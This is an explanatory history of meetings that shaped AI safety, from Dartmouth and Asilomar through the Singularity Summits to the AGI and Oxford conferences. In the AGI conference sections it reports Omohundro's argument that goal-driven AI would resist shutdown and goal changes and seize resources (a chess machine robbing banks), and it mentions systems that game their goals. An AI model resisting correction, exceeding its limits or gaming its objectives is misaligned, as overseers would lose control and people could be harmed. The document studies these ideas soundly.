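# Conferences and convenings that shaped the AI safety field

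## What conferences do for a research field, and two early models

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, above all from very capable ones. Around 2000, only a handful of writers and one small non-profit worked on it. By 2023 the field had its own research institutes, large donors and government bodies. Over those years the people involved met often, at public summits, small research workshops, closed conferences and eventually government summits. It can be hard to tell from outside whether those meetings changed what people believed and worked on, or brought together people whose views and work were already changing.

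Much of the field's work concerns alignment, or making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone tells a very capable system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because its goal gives weight to nothing else. The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in capability that would leave human intelligence far behind. If such a system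 had the wrong goals, it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe.

### Six kinds of meeting

The meetings that people in AI safety have held differ mainly in whom they admit and in what they leave behind.

| Kind | Who gets in | What it tends to produce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
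| Public summit | Anyone who buys a ticket | Talks, press coverage, new recruits | The Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012 |
| Research workshop | A few researchers picked for their skills | Proofs, draft papers, hires | Workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit |
| Invitation-only conference | Guests whom the organisers choose one by one | Contacts, open letters, a consensus statement | Puerto Rico, 2015 |
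| Conference workshop | People attending a larger academic conference | Short papers and talks on one theme | Safety sessions at machine learning conferences |
| Community conference | Applicants who share a movement's aims | One-to-one meetings, jobs, grants | EA Global, the conference series of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good |
| Government summit | State delegations, with some companies and researchers | Declarations, pledges, public bodies | Bletchley Park, England, 2023 |

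How a meeting admits people limits what it can show about persuasion. Organisers who choose every guest may have chosen people who already agreed, whereas a session at a large academic conference at least reaches people who came for something else. What a meeting produces determines what outsiders can check afterwards. Anyone can read a consensus statement, which sets out the agreed view of a meeting's participants, and see who later acted on it. A conversation over dinner may have more effect, but the only record is the memories of those who were there.

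Closed meetings often adopt the Chatham House Rule, named after a London think tank. Participants may use what they heard but may not reveal the name or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else who took part. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide to events at the research institute Resources for the Future, dates the rule's formal adoption to 1927. The rule encourages candour because a company's employee can question its plans aloud without seeing the remark published under her name the next day. But a historian may learn that an argument persuaded the participants and never learn who made it, or whether that person had an interest in the outcome.

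### Channels of influence

Management scholars call gatherings that shape a profession or an industry field-configuring events. In *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, Lampel and Meyer (2008) list among the defining features of these events a short duration, people from diverse organisations, and unstructured time to talk face to face. It helps to distinguish five channels through which such an event could have an effect.

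The simplest thing a conference does is introduce people who would not otherwise have worked together, and who then start a project. In the autumn of 1972, a conference in Honolulu on plasmids, small loops of bacterial DNA, gave the biologists Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen the chance to discuss a collaboration. Within a few months, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), they had spliced two plasmids together and put the hybrid into a bacterium.

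Meetings also spread ideas by presenting a claim to people who would never have looked for the paper and letting them question its author. Garud (2008) attended three conferences during the development of cochlear implants, devices that restore some hearing. *Conferences as Venues for the Configuration of Emerging Organizational Fields* describes how participants exchanged information there, but were also working out what the technology could become.

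A meeting can produce an agreed text that people who were absent can sign, cite or enforce. It can attract money from donors who attend or read about it. It can also make a subject respectable. Lampel and Meyer write that participants gain reputational resources at an event and use them elsewhere, and AI safety needed these more than most fields did. Burden and colleagues recall that Martin Rees, an astronomer who himself wrote about threats to humanity, placed two of the best-known writers on runaway machine intelligence at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it. Being seen to take such ideas seriously could harm a young academic's reputation. Attending a conference with eminent people would reduce that risk, even if nobody there heard a new argument.

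The strength of these channels depends on the event's standing. Some events have what Lampel and Meyer call a strong field mandate, meaning that the field's main actors have given the meeting authority to settle something, as they do with a standards body. At other events, participants never act collectively, and any influence comes from the small groups that form in the corridors. Lampel and Meyer also observe that such events often miss their intended outcomes, and that some events redirect a field even though nobody designed them to shape it.

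### The counterfactual problem

Lampel and Meyer describe field-configuring events as both products and drivers of a field's evolution. A field that is growing anyway will hold more conferences, so growth after a conference is weak evidence that the conference caused it.

The counterfactual effect of a conference on an attendee is the difference between what she did afterwards and what she would have done had she stayed at home, which is impossible to measure directly because nobody can observe what she would have done. For example, a machine learning researcher might attend a closed conference on AI risk in January and publish her first safety paper in October. The organisers could truthfully say that she entered the field after their meeting, but they invited her because a colleague had heard her worrying about the subject, and she gave up a weekend for it because she was already curious.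 She may even have had the paper half planned.

Other events crowd the same months. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, puts Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the Puerto Rico conference, an open letter on AI and the founding of the company OpenAI in 2015, and the decision of the foundation Open Philanthropy to make AI safety a focus area in 2016. Someone who changed course in 2016 had all of these to respond to. The most convincing evidence is therefore rather narrow: a project that its members trace to a particular conversation, say, or a rule that copies a meeting's text. Participants who report that they went home and carried on as before are just as informative, though organisers seldom advertise them. (Researchers have tried to measure the effects of conferences more directly in other fields.)

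### Dartmouth, 1956

In August 1955, John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and three colleagues, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, proposed a summer study of machine intelligence. They planned for ten people to work for two months (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). Their aims included getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one such problem if "a carefully selected group of scientists" worked on it together for a summer.

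The summer did not go as planned. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalls asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and receiving $7,500 in December, when most of the people he wanted already had other plans. Some never came, and almost all of the rest came for short stays that did not all overlap. He writes that there was "no real joint work" and no report. Those already working on AI mainly continued with their previous approaches, and those who mainly worked on other things did not take up AI.

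Participants did take some ideas away with them. Minsky suggested that a program could use a figure to guide its reasoning in geometry. Rochester took this idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy learned about list processing, a way of organising data in a program, from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleague Shaw, and it led him to the programming language Lisp. These results were modest, though McCarthy adds that many conferences perhaps produce no more.

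McCarthy does claim that the name had an important effect. Shannon had wanted a modest title for an earlier collection of papers, avoiding any hint of machine intelligence, and McCarthy found many of the papers that arrived pedestrian. For the summer study he chose "artificial intelligence" in order to "nail the flag to the mast". He remembers that when he and Minsky asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for an AI laboratory in the spring of 1958, the response was enthusiastic, when it might have been a blank stare.

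McCarthy wrote from memory, without interviews or documents, and said that the job needed a historian. He is more credible when he says the scientific results were thin, which was against his interest to admit, than when he describes the power of a name he had picked himself. Newell and Simon, who had the strongest results at Dartmouth, had begun their work in 1954, before the meeting, and went on calling it "complex information processing" for some years. Dartmouth plausibly made it easier for others to recognise and fund such research as one subject.

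### Asilomar, 1975

The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA had a much narrower task. Recombinant DNA is a technique for moving genes from the cells of one species into those of another. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters with DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. In 1973, at a summer conference in New Hampshire, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described how easily an enzyme could now splice DNA from different sources. Alarmed participants got half an hour on the last morning to discuss their concerns, and the meeting voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee.

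In July 1974 the committee, which Berg chaired, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

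About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Berg settled the guest list himself, and critics have faulted it for leaving out the wider public. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. According to Fredrickson, the scientists spent most of three days on technical talks and arguments over whose experiments looked dangerous. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers explained legal liability to them and suggested that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. This made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote through the night, and by lunchtime the next day the participants had approved the statement by a show of hands. Four or five voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

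The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) ended the pause for most experiments and assigned each class of them to one of four containment levels, based on estimated risk. Minimal risk required laboratory coats and no eating at the bench. Low risk added a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work likely to produce a spray. Moderate risk required gloves, air pressure lower than in the corridor, and host organisms that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. High risk required air locks, a shower on the way out and treatment of the exhaust air. A few kinds of experiment remained off limits, including any that used genes for toxins.

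The provisional Asilomar statement was not binding, and Berg and colleagues could only urge scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies wrote codes of practice. But the new NIH committee held its first meeting the day after the conference closed, and adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The Guidelines that NIH (1976) issued in June of the following year were stricter than the Asilomar statement and applied immediately to the agency's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how they worked. Each type of experiment required a particular grade of laboratory and a particular grade of weakened organism. The laboratory grades ran from P1, equivalent to a hospital's diagnostic laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove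 ports in airtight cabinets. A committee at each institution oversaw compliance.

Here too, it is hard to know what would have happened without the conference. The 1974 letter, which seven scientists had worked out in a single day at MIT, had already requested an NIH committee, so some set of rules would probably have followed even if 150 people had not met in California. Fredrickson is also not a neutral historian of these events, since he issued the Guidelines as director of NIH. Still, some results are hard to explain without the conference. Its own text became the interim rules. Talbot credits it with the concept of biological containment, the use of organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Fredrickson says the idea was not completely new, but reports that after an afternoon session on it, one group of participants stayed up and designed a safer virus on paper by morning.

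Asilomar had two things that a bare statement of principle lacks. It dealt with a specific practice, so a committee could classify a proposed experiment and check whether the laboratory met the standard, which a general appeal to do genetic research responsibly would not have allowed. It also had a funder with power over the researchers. The rules could also change as evidence came in. NIH relaxed them in 1978, after experts agreed in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless.

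The Guidelines were binding, for the most part, only on publicly funded research. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Private companies could choose whether to follow the Guidelines, except in the few states and towns that passed their own rules.

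## The Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012

In 2006 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit in California that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was worried about a kind of AI that nobody was close to building. Unlike at Asilomar, where scientists could restrict their own experiments, there were no experiments to restrict yet. Very few academics shared the institute's worry, so it addressed the public instead.

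Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its formal mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for AI that stays beneficial to people however capable it becomes. On 13 May 2006 the institute and Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program held the Singularity Summit, a free one-day event. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) circulated in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, described the Singularity as the hypothetical creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates over the coming decades. The keynote speaker, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had published *The Singularity Is Near* the year before. He predicted that civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent" by the 2040s. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of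 the two moderators, and his hedge fund was a sponsor.

MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive of the talks, names the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders of the series. At the time, however, the institute's director, Tyler Emerson, credited Stanford. When the life-extension blog Fight Aging! called the institute the main force behind the event, he wrote in to say that it was "a Stanford event" which the institute only co-sponsored (*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*). A university's name was valuable to a subject with so little academic standing. Emerson wanted publicity to help the institute recruit. He wrote that it had to hire exceptionally gifted researchers to find out whether Friendly AI was possible, and that it needed contacts, awareness and legitimacy to attract them.

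### Seven summits

| Year | Place | Attendance | Among the speakers | Items on AI risk or safety, judging by title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | About 1,800 | Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| 2007 | San Francisco | No figure found | Peter Norvig, Rodney Brooks, Stephen Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| 2008 | San Jose | No figure found | Ray Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge, Justin Rattner, Cynthia Breazeal | 0 of 15 |
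| 2009 | New York | No figure found | David Chalmers, Marcus Hutter, Anna Salamon, Peter Thiel | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| 2010 | San Francisco | No figure found | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Randi, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| 2011 | New York | No figure found | Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Stephen Wolfram, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| 2012 | San Francisco | No figure found | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Peter Norvig, Luke Muehlhauser | 1 of 17 (6%) |

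A blogger who had worked with Emerson on the 2006 summit gave a count of more than 1,800 filled seats, with another 1,000 people on the waiting list, according to Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. The attendance figures for later summits are only general claims. MIRI puts the usual audience at over 800, and a talk announcement from IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, repeats the institute's own estimate of about 1,000.

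The last column is based on the titles in MIRI's archive, including those of panels and introductions. A title counts if it names a danger from advanced AI or a way to steer AI or keep it safe. This test is crude. It excludes Yudkowsky's 2006 talk, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion", although the press release described him as asking how to shape that explosion for humanity's benefit. The archive also has gaps. Still, only 8 of the 148 items pass, and counting every title that might have touched on the subject would raise the total only to around 20, or one in seven. Most of the rest dealt with brain science, longer lives, forecasts of computing power, and plans for building general AI. The 2008 programme covered personal genomics and the X Prize but had no title on AI risk.

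### Arguments on stage

The press release for the 2006 summit advertised a public discussion of a controversial scenario and listed a question for each of nine speakers. Kurzweil would ask whether the Singularity would arrive gradually or suddenly and how humans would stay in control, while Bostrom would ask whether superintelligence could help reduce existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war.

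The sharpest objection that bloggers reported came from the author Bill McKibben, who appeared from Maine as a life-size 3D image, and it had little to do with either question. He attacked the speakers' hope of abolishing death, saying that people should aim to live rather than to live forever, and that they were already less happy than 50 years earlier. One blogger dismissed this as a platitude. Another noted with some dismay that the loudest applause of the day went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views", so the audience was evidently willing to hear futurism criticised. But McKibben thought the promised future was undesirable, whereas Yudkowsky feared that it might kill everyone by accident.

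At the 2009 summit, Thiel, its main backer, and Yudkowsky, its main theorist, both talked about saving the world but had rather different dangers in mind. According to Hodson's magazine investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel told the audience that his greatest fear was a Singularity that took too long, not an uprising of robots, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. He later sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing. The moderator asked when they had first wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel replied that once he had learned of the Singularity it was natural to join in and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that once he saw there was a problem, it never occurred to him not to.

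At the 2012 summit, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford presented a study he wrote with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. They examined 257 published predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Many put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they were made in the 1950s or the 2000s, and experts seemed to do no better than anyone else. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) concluded that nobody could confidently call such AI near or far off, and that people should plan for both. This claim was more modest than Kurzweil's forecasts from exponential curves and easier to defend. The newsletter now carries a warning that the findings rest on an error in the dataset.

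### Donors, recruits and the press

It is hard to find a donor or researcher who demonstrably came to the institute through a summit. By Emerson's account, Thiel was already involved before the first one, partly because Yudkowsky's work had impressed him. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the key funders of the early field. Tallinn spoke at the last two summits, but that shows only that the organisers knew him by then.

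The institute thought that the recruiting had worked. Luke Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, wrote in the December 2012 newsletter that it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. He credited the summits, the online forum Less Wrong and other programmes together, without giving separate figures for each. The same newsletter profiles Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer who transcribed recordings of the 2012 talks and had discovered the community's ideas through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction. His is only one case, but it shows that counting the people at the summits could easily have overstated how many recruits the summits brought in.

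Press coverage is easier to document. The Singularity Institute (2009) boasted in a press release of a front-page story in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, and the list of coverage it gave its hosts at IDSIA included *TIME*, *Scientific American* and *The New York Times*. Few non-profits of its size could have matched that. Some of the reporting was unclear about what the organisation was, however. In *The Singularity Summit*, a notice for the 2010 event, Xconomy wrote that Kurzweil and Thiel had founded the institute itself in 2006. Readers had no reason to suspect that it was six years older, or that its founder's main concern was a catastrophe.

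### The introduction to DeepMind's first backer

The best-documented consequence of the summits is an investment in a company that wanted to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, spoke at the San Francisco summit in August 2010. He said that some researchers had tried to write down all the rules of thought, and that others were trying to copy the brain's wiring, which he thought was the wrong level to work at. He proposed to imitate the brain's general methods of processing information. The name DeepMind appeared in the corner of his first slide. Hodson writes that nobody had yet mentioned the name in public.

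Hodson describes the lecture as a pretext. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Thiel. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money*, a history of the AI race for *The New York Times*, that one of Hassabis's two colleagues had met Yudkowsky years before. Yudkowsky found them speaking slots, which ensured that Thiel would invite them to a party. *Ego, fear and money*, too, credits Yudkowsky with introducing Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis expected many people to be pitching ideas, so he opened with chess. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) relays his remark that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, two pieces of equal value. Hodson reports that DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Tallinn also invested but,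 by his own account, only from the second round.

DeepMind's own podcast notes, *Demis Hassabis*, link to the 2010 talk and say that his love of chess helped him get start-up funding. The claim about his motive is weaker, because Hodson spoke to 25 people, most anonymously, and Hassabis declined to be interviewed. It is also unclear how much depended on the summit, since the link to Yudkowsky was older and a founder who had pursued one invitation for a year might well have found another way to Thiel. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a recent history of DeepMind, suggests that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because so few others would have made it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind would probably have had difficulty finding another early backer with those tastes.

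The effect on AI safety was ambiguous. An institute that warned about AGI had helped to finance DeepMind, one of the first companies to pursue it. Without that help, a less cautious team might have taken the lead, or everyone might have had more time to prepare for AGI. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly secured an agreement that gave an ethics board control of any future AGI technology, though Hodson's account of the agreement's legal force comes from one unnamed source.

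### The sale

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the summit. Singularity University ran courses for business leaders and students at a NASA research park in California. Kurzweil, the summit's best-known speaker, was its co-founder and chancellor. The deal included the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain, and required the institute to find a new name. The institute would still help produce the summit in some later years. Neither side's announcement gave a price.

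The buyer wanted a larger conference covering the subjects it taught, from energy to entrepreneurship. Muehlhauser said he wanted to sell to prevent further confusion between the two organisations and to raise money for technical research. He explained that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the institute set out to study self-improving AI. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", and the institute could not use that fund for running costs.

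He told supporters that the institute had spent 12 years mainly building a movement and could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, and in November it had tried out a week-long workshop for four people, a format that would replace the summits. A public audience was useful while the institute needed donors and sympathisers, but it could do little to help researchers with proofs.

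### Did futurism harm the cause?

Critics could argue that the summits led people to associate AI risk with immortality, and so delayed its acceptance among scientists. There is decent evidence for the first claim. Hodson, looking back at the titles of the 2010 talks, found them "messianic", and picked out "AI against Aging" and "Modifying the Boundary between Life and Death". *Timeline of AI safety* describes the period up to 2012 as one of close ties to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. The summits covered the question of whether a machine might pursue the wrong goal alongside talks on regenerative medicine and uploaded brains.

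A version of the complaint reached the organisers before the first summit. In April 2006 Kip Werking, commenting on Fight Aging!, said that the institute looked enthusiastic about an event it claimed to dread. He asked why anyone would hasten the Singularity if it was more likely than not to be a disaster. He granted that a careful group might want to get there before a careless one, but he quoted the institute's website, which gave its purpose as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", with no condition attached. Emerson answered that the aim was to learn whether Friendly AI was feasible and to build it only if the research supported doing so. He admitted that some of the website was four or five years out of date. His account of the institute's intentions was fair, but Werking was objecting to the impression it gave, and Emerson largely conceded that point.

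The organisers' better defence is that they had few alternatives. Muehlhauser argued in 2012 that the movement-building had been necessary because it produced the supporters and potential researchers on whom everything else depended. Fight Aging! went further and argued that taking the most extreme position the facts allow is useful in itself, because it widens the range of ideas that other people find reasonable. The futurist billing did not keep serious scientists away, either. Norvig and Brooks, both established AI researchers, agreed to speak.

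The second half of the charge, that the association caused a delay, is much harder to show. AI risk gained respectability after the institute gave up the Singularity name, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and new funding arrived in the same few years. Without the summits, the field might have seemed less eccentric in 2012, but it might also have had fewer people and less money. The strongest evidence that the name had become a burden is the institute's willingness to sell it.

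## Academic meetings on general AI and its risks, 2008 to 2014

While the Singularity Summits were aimed at the public, researchers began to discuss general AI at academic meetings, where speakers usually had to pass review or be invited. Enthusiasts founded a yearly conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2008. That same year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers, set up a panel on the field's long-term future. In 2011 and 2012, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the research centre that Bostrom led at Oxford, brought together philosophers and AGI researchers. These groups disagreed about whether human-level AI was near, and the people who expected it soon disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

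### The AGI conferences

Ben Goertzel, of the company Novamente, thought that AI researchers had abandoned their original goal of building thinking machines because it was very hard, and had settled for programs that did one narrow task well. In *Announcement*, Goertzel (2007) invited people to a conference in Memphis in March 2008, which he hoped would help in "crystallizing AGI as a coherent and critical field of research". He particularly wanted papers with a theory of intelligence as a whole, an engineering plan and some concrete results. Anonymous reviewers would assess the papers, but anyone could attend.

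The first conference, AGI-08, took place at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008, in cooperation with AAAI. Most of the 32 full papers and 9 position statements in its proceedings dealt with how to build a mind. Several described cognitive architectures, which are designs meant to combine abilities such as memory, learning and reasoning in one system. Goertzel and his colleagues reported on teaching virtual animals in the online world Second Life, and Hugo de Garis's team described a plan to build an artificial brain in China. According to the *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, the organisers received 67 submissions in 2009 and accepted 33 as full papers and 13 as position papers. According to the call for papers for AGI-09, they capped attendance at 150, so these events were much smaller than the summits.

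Judging by the titles, Ronald Arkin's paper on building ethical limits into robots that can kill was the only one in the main programme of the AGI-08 conference about keeping a machine's behaviour within bounds. The organisers addressed the wider questions at a workshop after the conference. They felt that people who debated the effects of AGI at futurist events did not always know the technical work, and they intended the workshop to correct that. Its talks covered topics including utopia, consciousness and a coming war over artificial minds.

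One of them, Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", made an argument that became standard in AI safety. A system with almost any goal will fail to achieve it if someone switches the system off, so it has a reason to protect itself. It will also fail at its present goal if someone gives it a different one, so it has a reason to resist that too. Extra resources and greater intelligence help with nearly every task, so it has a reason to acquire resources and improve itself. Nobody has to program these drives or intend any harm. Burden and colleagues link this argument to Bostrom's later "instrumental convergence", the claim that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones.

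In Memphis, Omohundro also sat on the main conference's panel on the future of AGI research, according to the AGI-08 schedule. Later AGI conferences accepted safety papers into their proceedings, including two by Mark Waser, in 2010 and 2011. In the second, Waser proposed an alternative to Yudkowsky's Friendly AI that he called "Simpler, Safer, and Wiser," so not everyone who took safety seriously at these meetings accepted the Singularity Institute's approach.

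To encourage such work, the institute offered a $1,000 prize for the best paper on AGI safety at the 2012 meetings. The Oxford Martin School advertised the prize in its call for papers, *Artificial General Intelligence*. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison won it (Hobson 2012, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*). His paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, proposed a two-stage design for powerful systems that would avoid some known ways of going wrong. Seven years later, Hibbard wrote in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) that people had largely forgotten the paper. He thought its ideas were very similar to those in a new book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, though he was judging his own work.

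Researchers still presented technical safety work at the AGI conferences. MIRI (2016) reported that Marcus Hutter's research group was about to present several alignment papers at AGI-16, including one on how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward. The AGI Society (2026) scheduled the nineteenth conference in the series, AGI-26, for 27 to 30 July 2026 in San Francisco.

### The AAAI panel, 2008 to 2009

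Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Part of its job was to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines, including Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. AAAI lists 25 members, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. The list does not include Goertzel or anyone from the Singularity Institute or FHI, the people who were pressing those concerns hardest.

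The members worked in three groups by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre on 21 and 22 February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the parallel with the biologists' meeting of 1975 but warned against taking it too far. The biologists' techniques had been changing fast, whereas AI scientists openly said they were somewhat disappointed by the pace of their field.

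Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" among the panelists about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that dealt with these scenarios suggested a campaign to tell the public how unlikely they were and to turn attention to nearer problems.

Yet the same group saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do, to minimise unexpected outcomes. This is recognisably a safety agenda, whatever the group thought of superintelligence. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, to help judge how likely and dangerous each was.

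The rest of the panel's recommendations concerned problems that were closer at hand:

- using AI to protect privacy;
- passing control smoothly between people and machines;
- getting systems to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties;
- defending against malware that learns about its victims and acts in secret;
- deciding who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake;
- studying how people respond to machines that appear to care about them.

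Few people knew more about the state of AI in 2009 than these 25, so their scepticism deserves some weight. But the chairs published the conclusion with very little of the reasoning behind it and no probabilities, and some members wanted a better definition of the event that the panel considered unlikely. A 2012 book reprinted the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, alongside two replies, and kept its original note that the final report had yet to appear. In one reply, Itamar Arel argued that researchers should start by assuming that human-level AI was possible and ask how much time people would have to control it. He wrote that simply dismissing the possibility might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". The other reply, by the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity, was surprisingly relaxed and agreed with the panel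 that better collaboration between people and machines was important.

### Oxford, 2011 and 2012

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) mixed disciplines at its meetings more than the AGI conferences did. Its Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011 covered philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence over a long weekend, and opened with a symposium on a book about the unity of consciousness.

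In December 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hosted AGI-12, the fifth AGI conference, and ran its own conference on the impacts and risks of AGI (AGI-Impacts) alongside it at St Anne's College. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised the academic side with Bostrom, edited a journal issue of the resulting papers. Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, credits the AGI researchers with initiating the connection and says the vast majority of them came to both events. FHI's audience therefore included people trying to build the technology it was worried about. Reviewers accepted 11 of 39 submissions in blind review.

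In a keynote, Omohundro took his argument about drives further. He argued that a machine whose only goal is to win at chess could use more computing power and money, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. He wanted engineers to rely on systems they could mathematically prove safe. András Kornai reached a much more hopeful conclusion. Drawing on the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth, he argued that any artificial agent with enough rationality and autonomy would necessarily come to understand what is moral. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, implies that nobody should count on this. The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent that understands morality must also care about it, since a capable chess machine might know that bank robbery is wrong and still have no goal except to win.

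Other speakers disagreed about whether designers could supply the right goals. Goertzel described an architecture that he thought might keep its benevolent aims as it learned and grew more intelligent. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov suggested that a machine could learn values from more "mature" systems instead of pursuing a reward. Miles Brundage doubted that giving machines an ethical code could solve the problem, because the difficulties lay in ethics itself. If people cannot state a consistent set of principles, programmers have nothing complete to copy. Roman Yampolskiy looked at systems that satisfy their own goals in easy but useless ways.

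Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed five famous predictions about AI, made in the Dartmouth proposal and by Ray Kurzweil, Omohundro, and two philosophers critical of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. The predictions did badly, and the optimistic ones did worst.

Most of the proposals assumed that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, rather like a person, but Müller thought it might not be. He worried that work on such an unknown object could look "more like theological speculation than like science". He still considered the research worth doing, and compared the situation to boarding a plane with a 3% chance of crashing, which nobody would do. The comparison is persuasive if 3% is roughly right, but Müller also questioned whether anyone yet knew enough to study the subject rigorously.

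He also noticed that only one submission had "singularity" in its title or subtitle, and he judged that the word was now "pretty much discredited in academic circles". AGI-Impacts opened four days after the Singularity Institute announced that it had sold its name.

### Polling the participants

FHI used both Oxford meetings to ask people when human-level AI would arrive. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the results of a paper questionnaire handed out at Winter Intelligence, which 35 people returned. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could replace humans "in virtually all cognitive tasks", assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2050, but individual answers ran from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought it would never happen. Many respondents gave substantial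 weight to both extremely good and extremely bad consequences.

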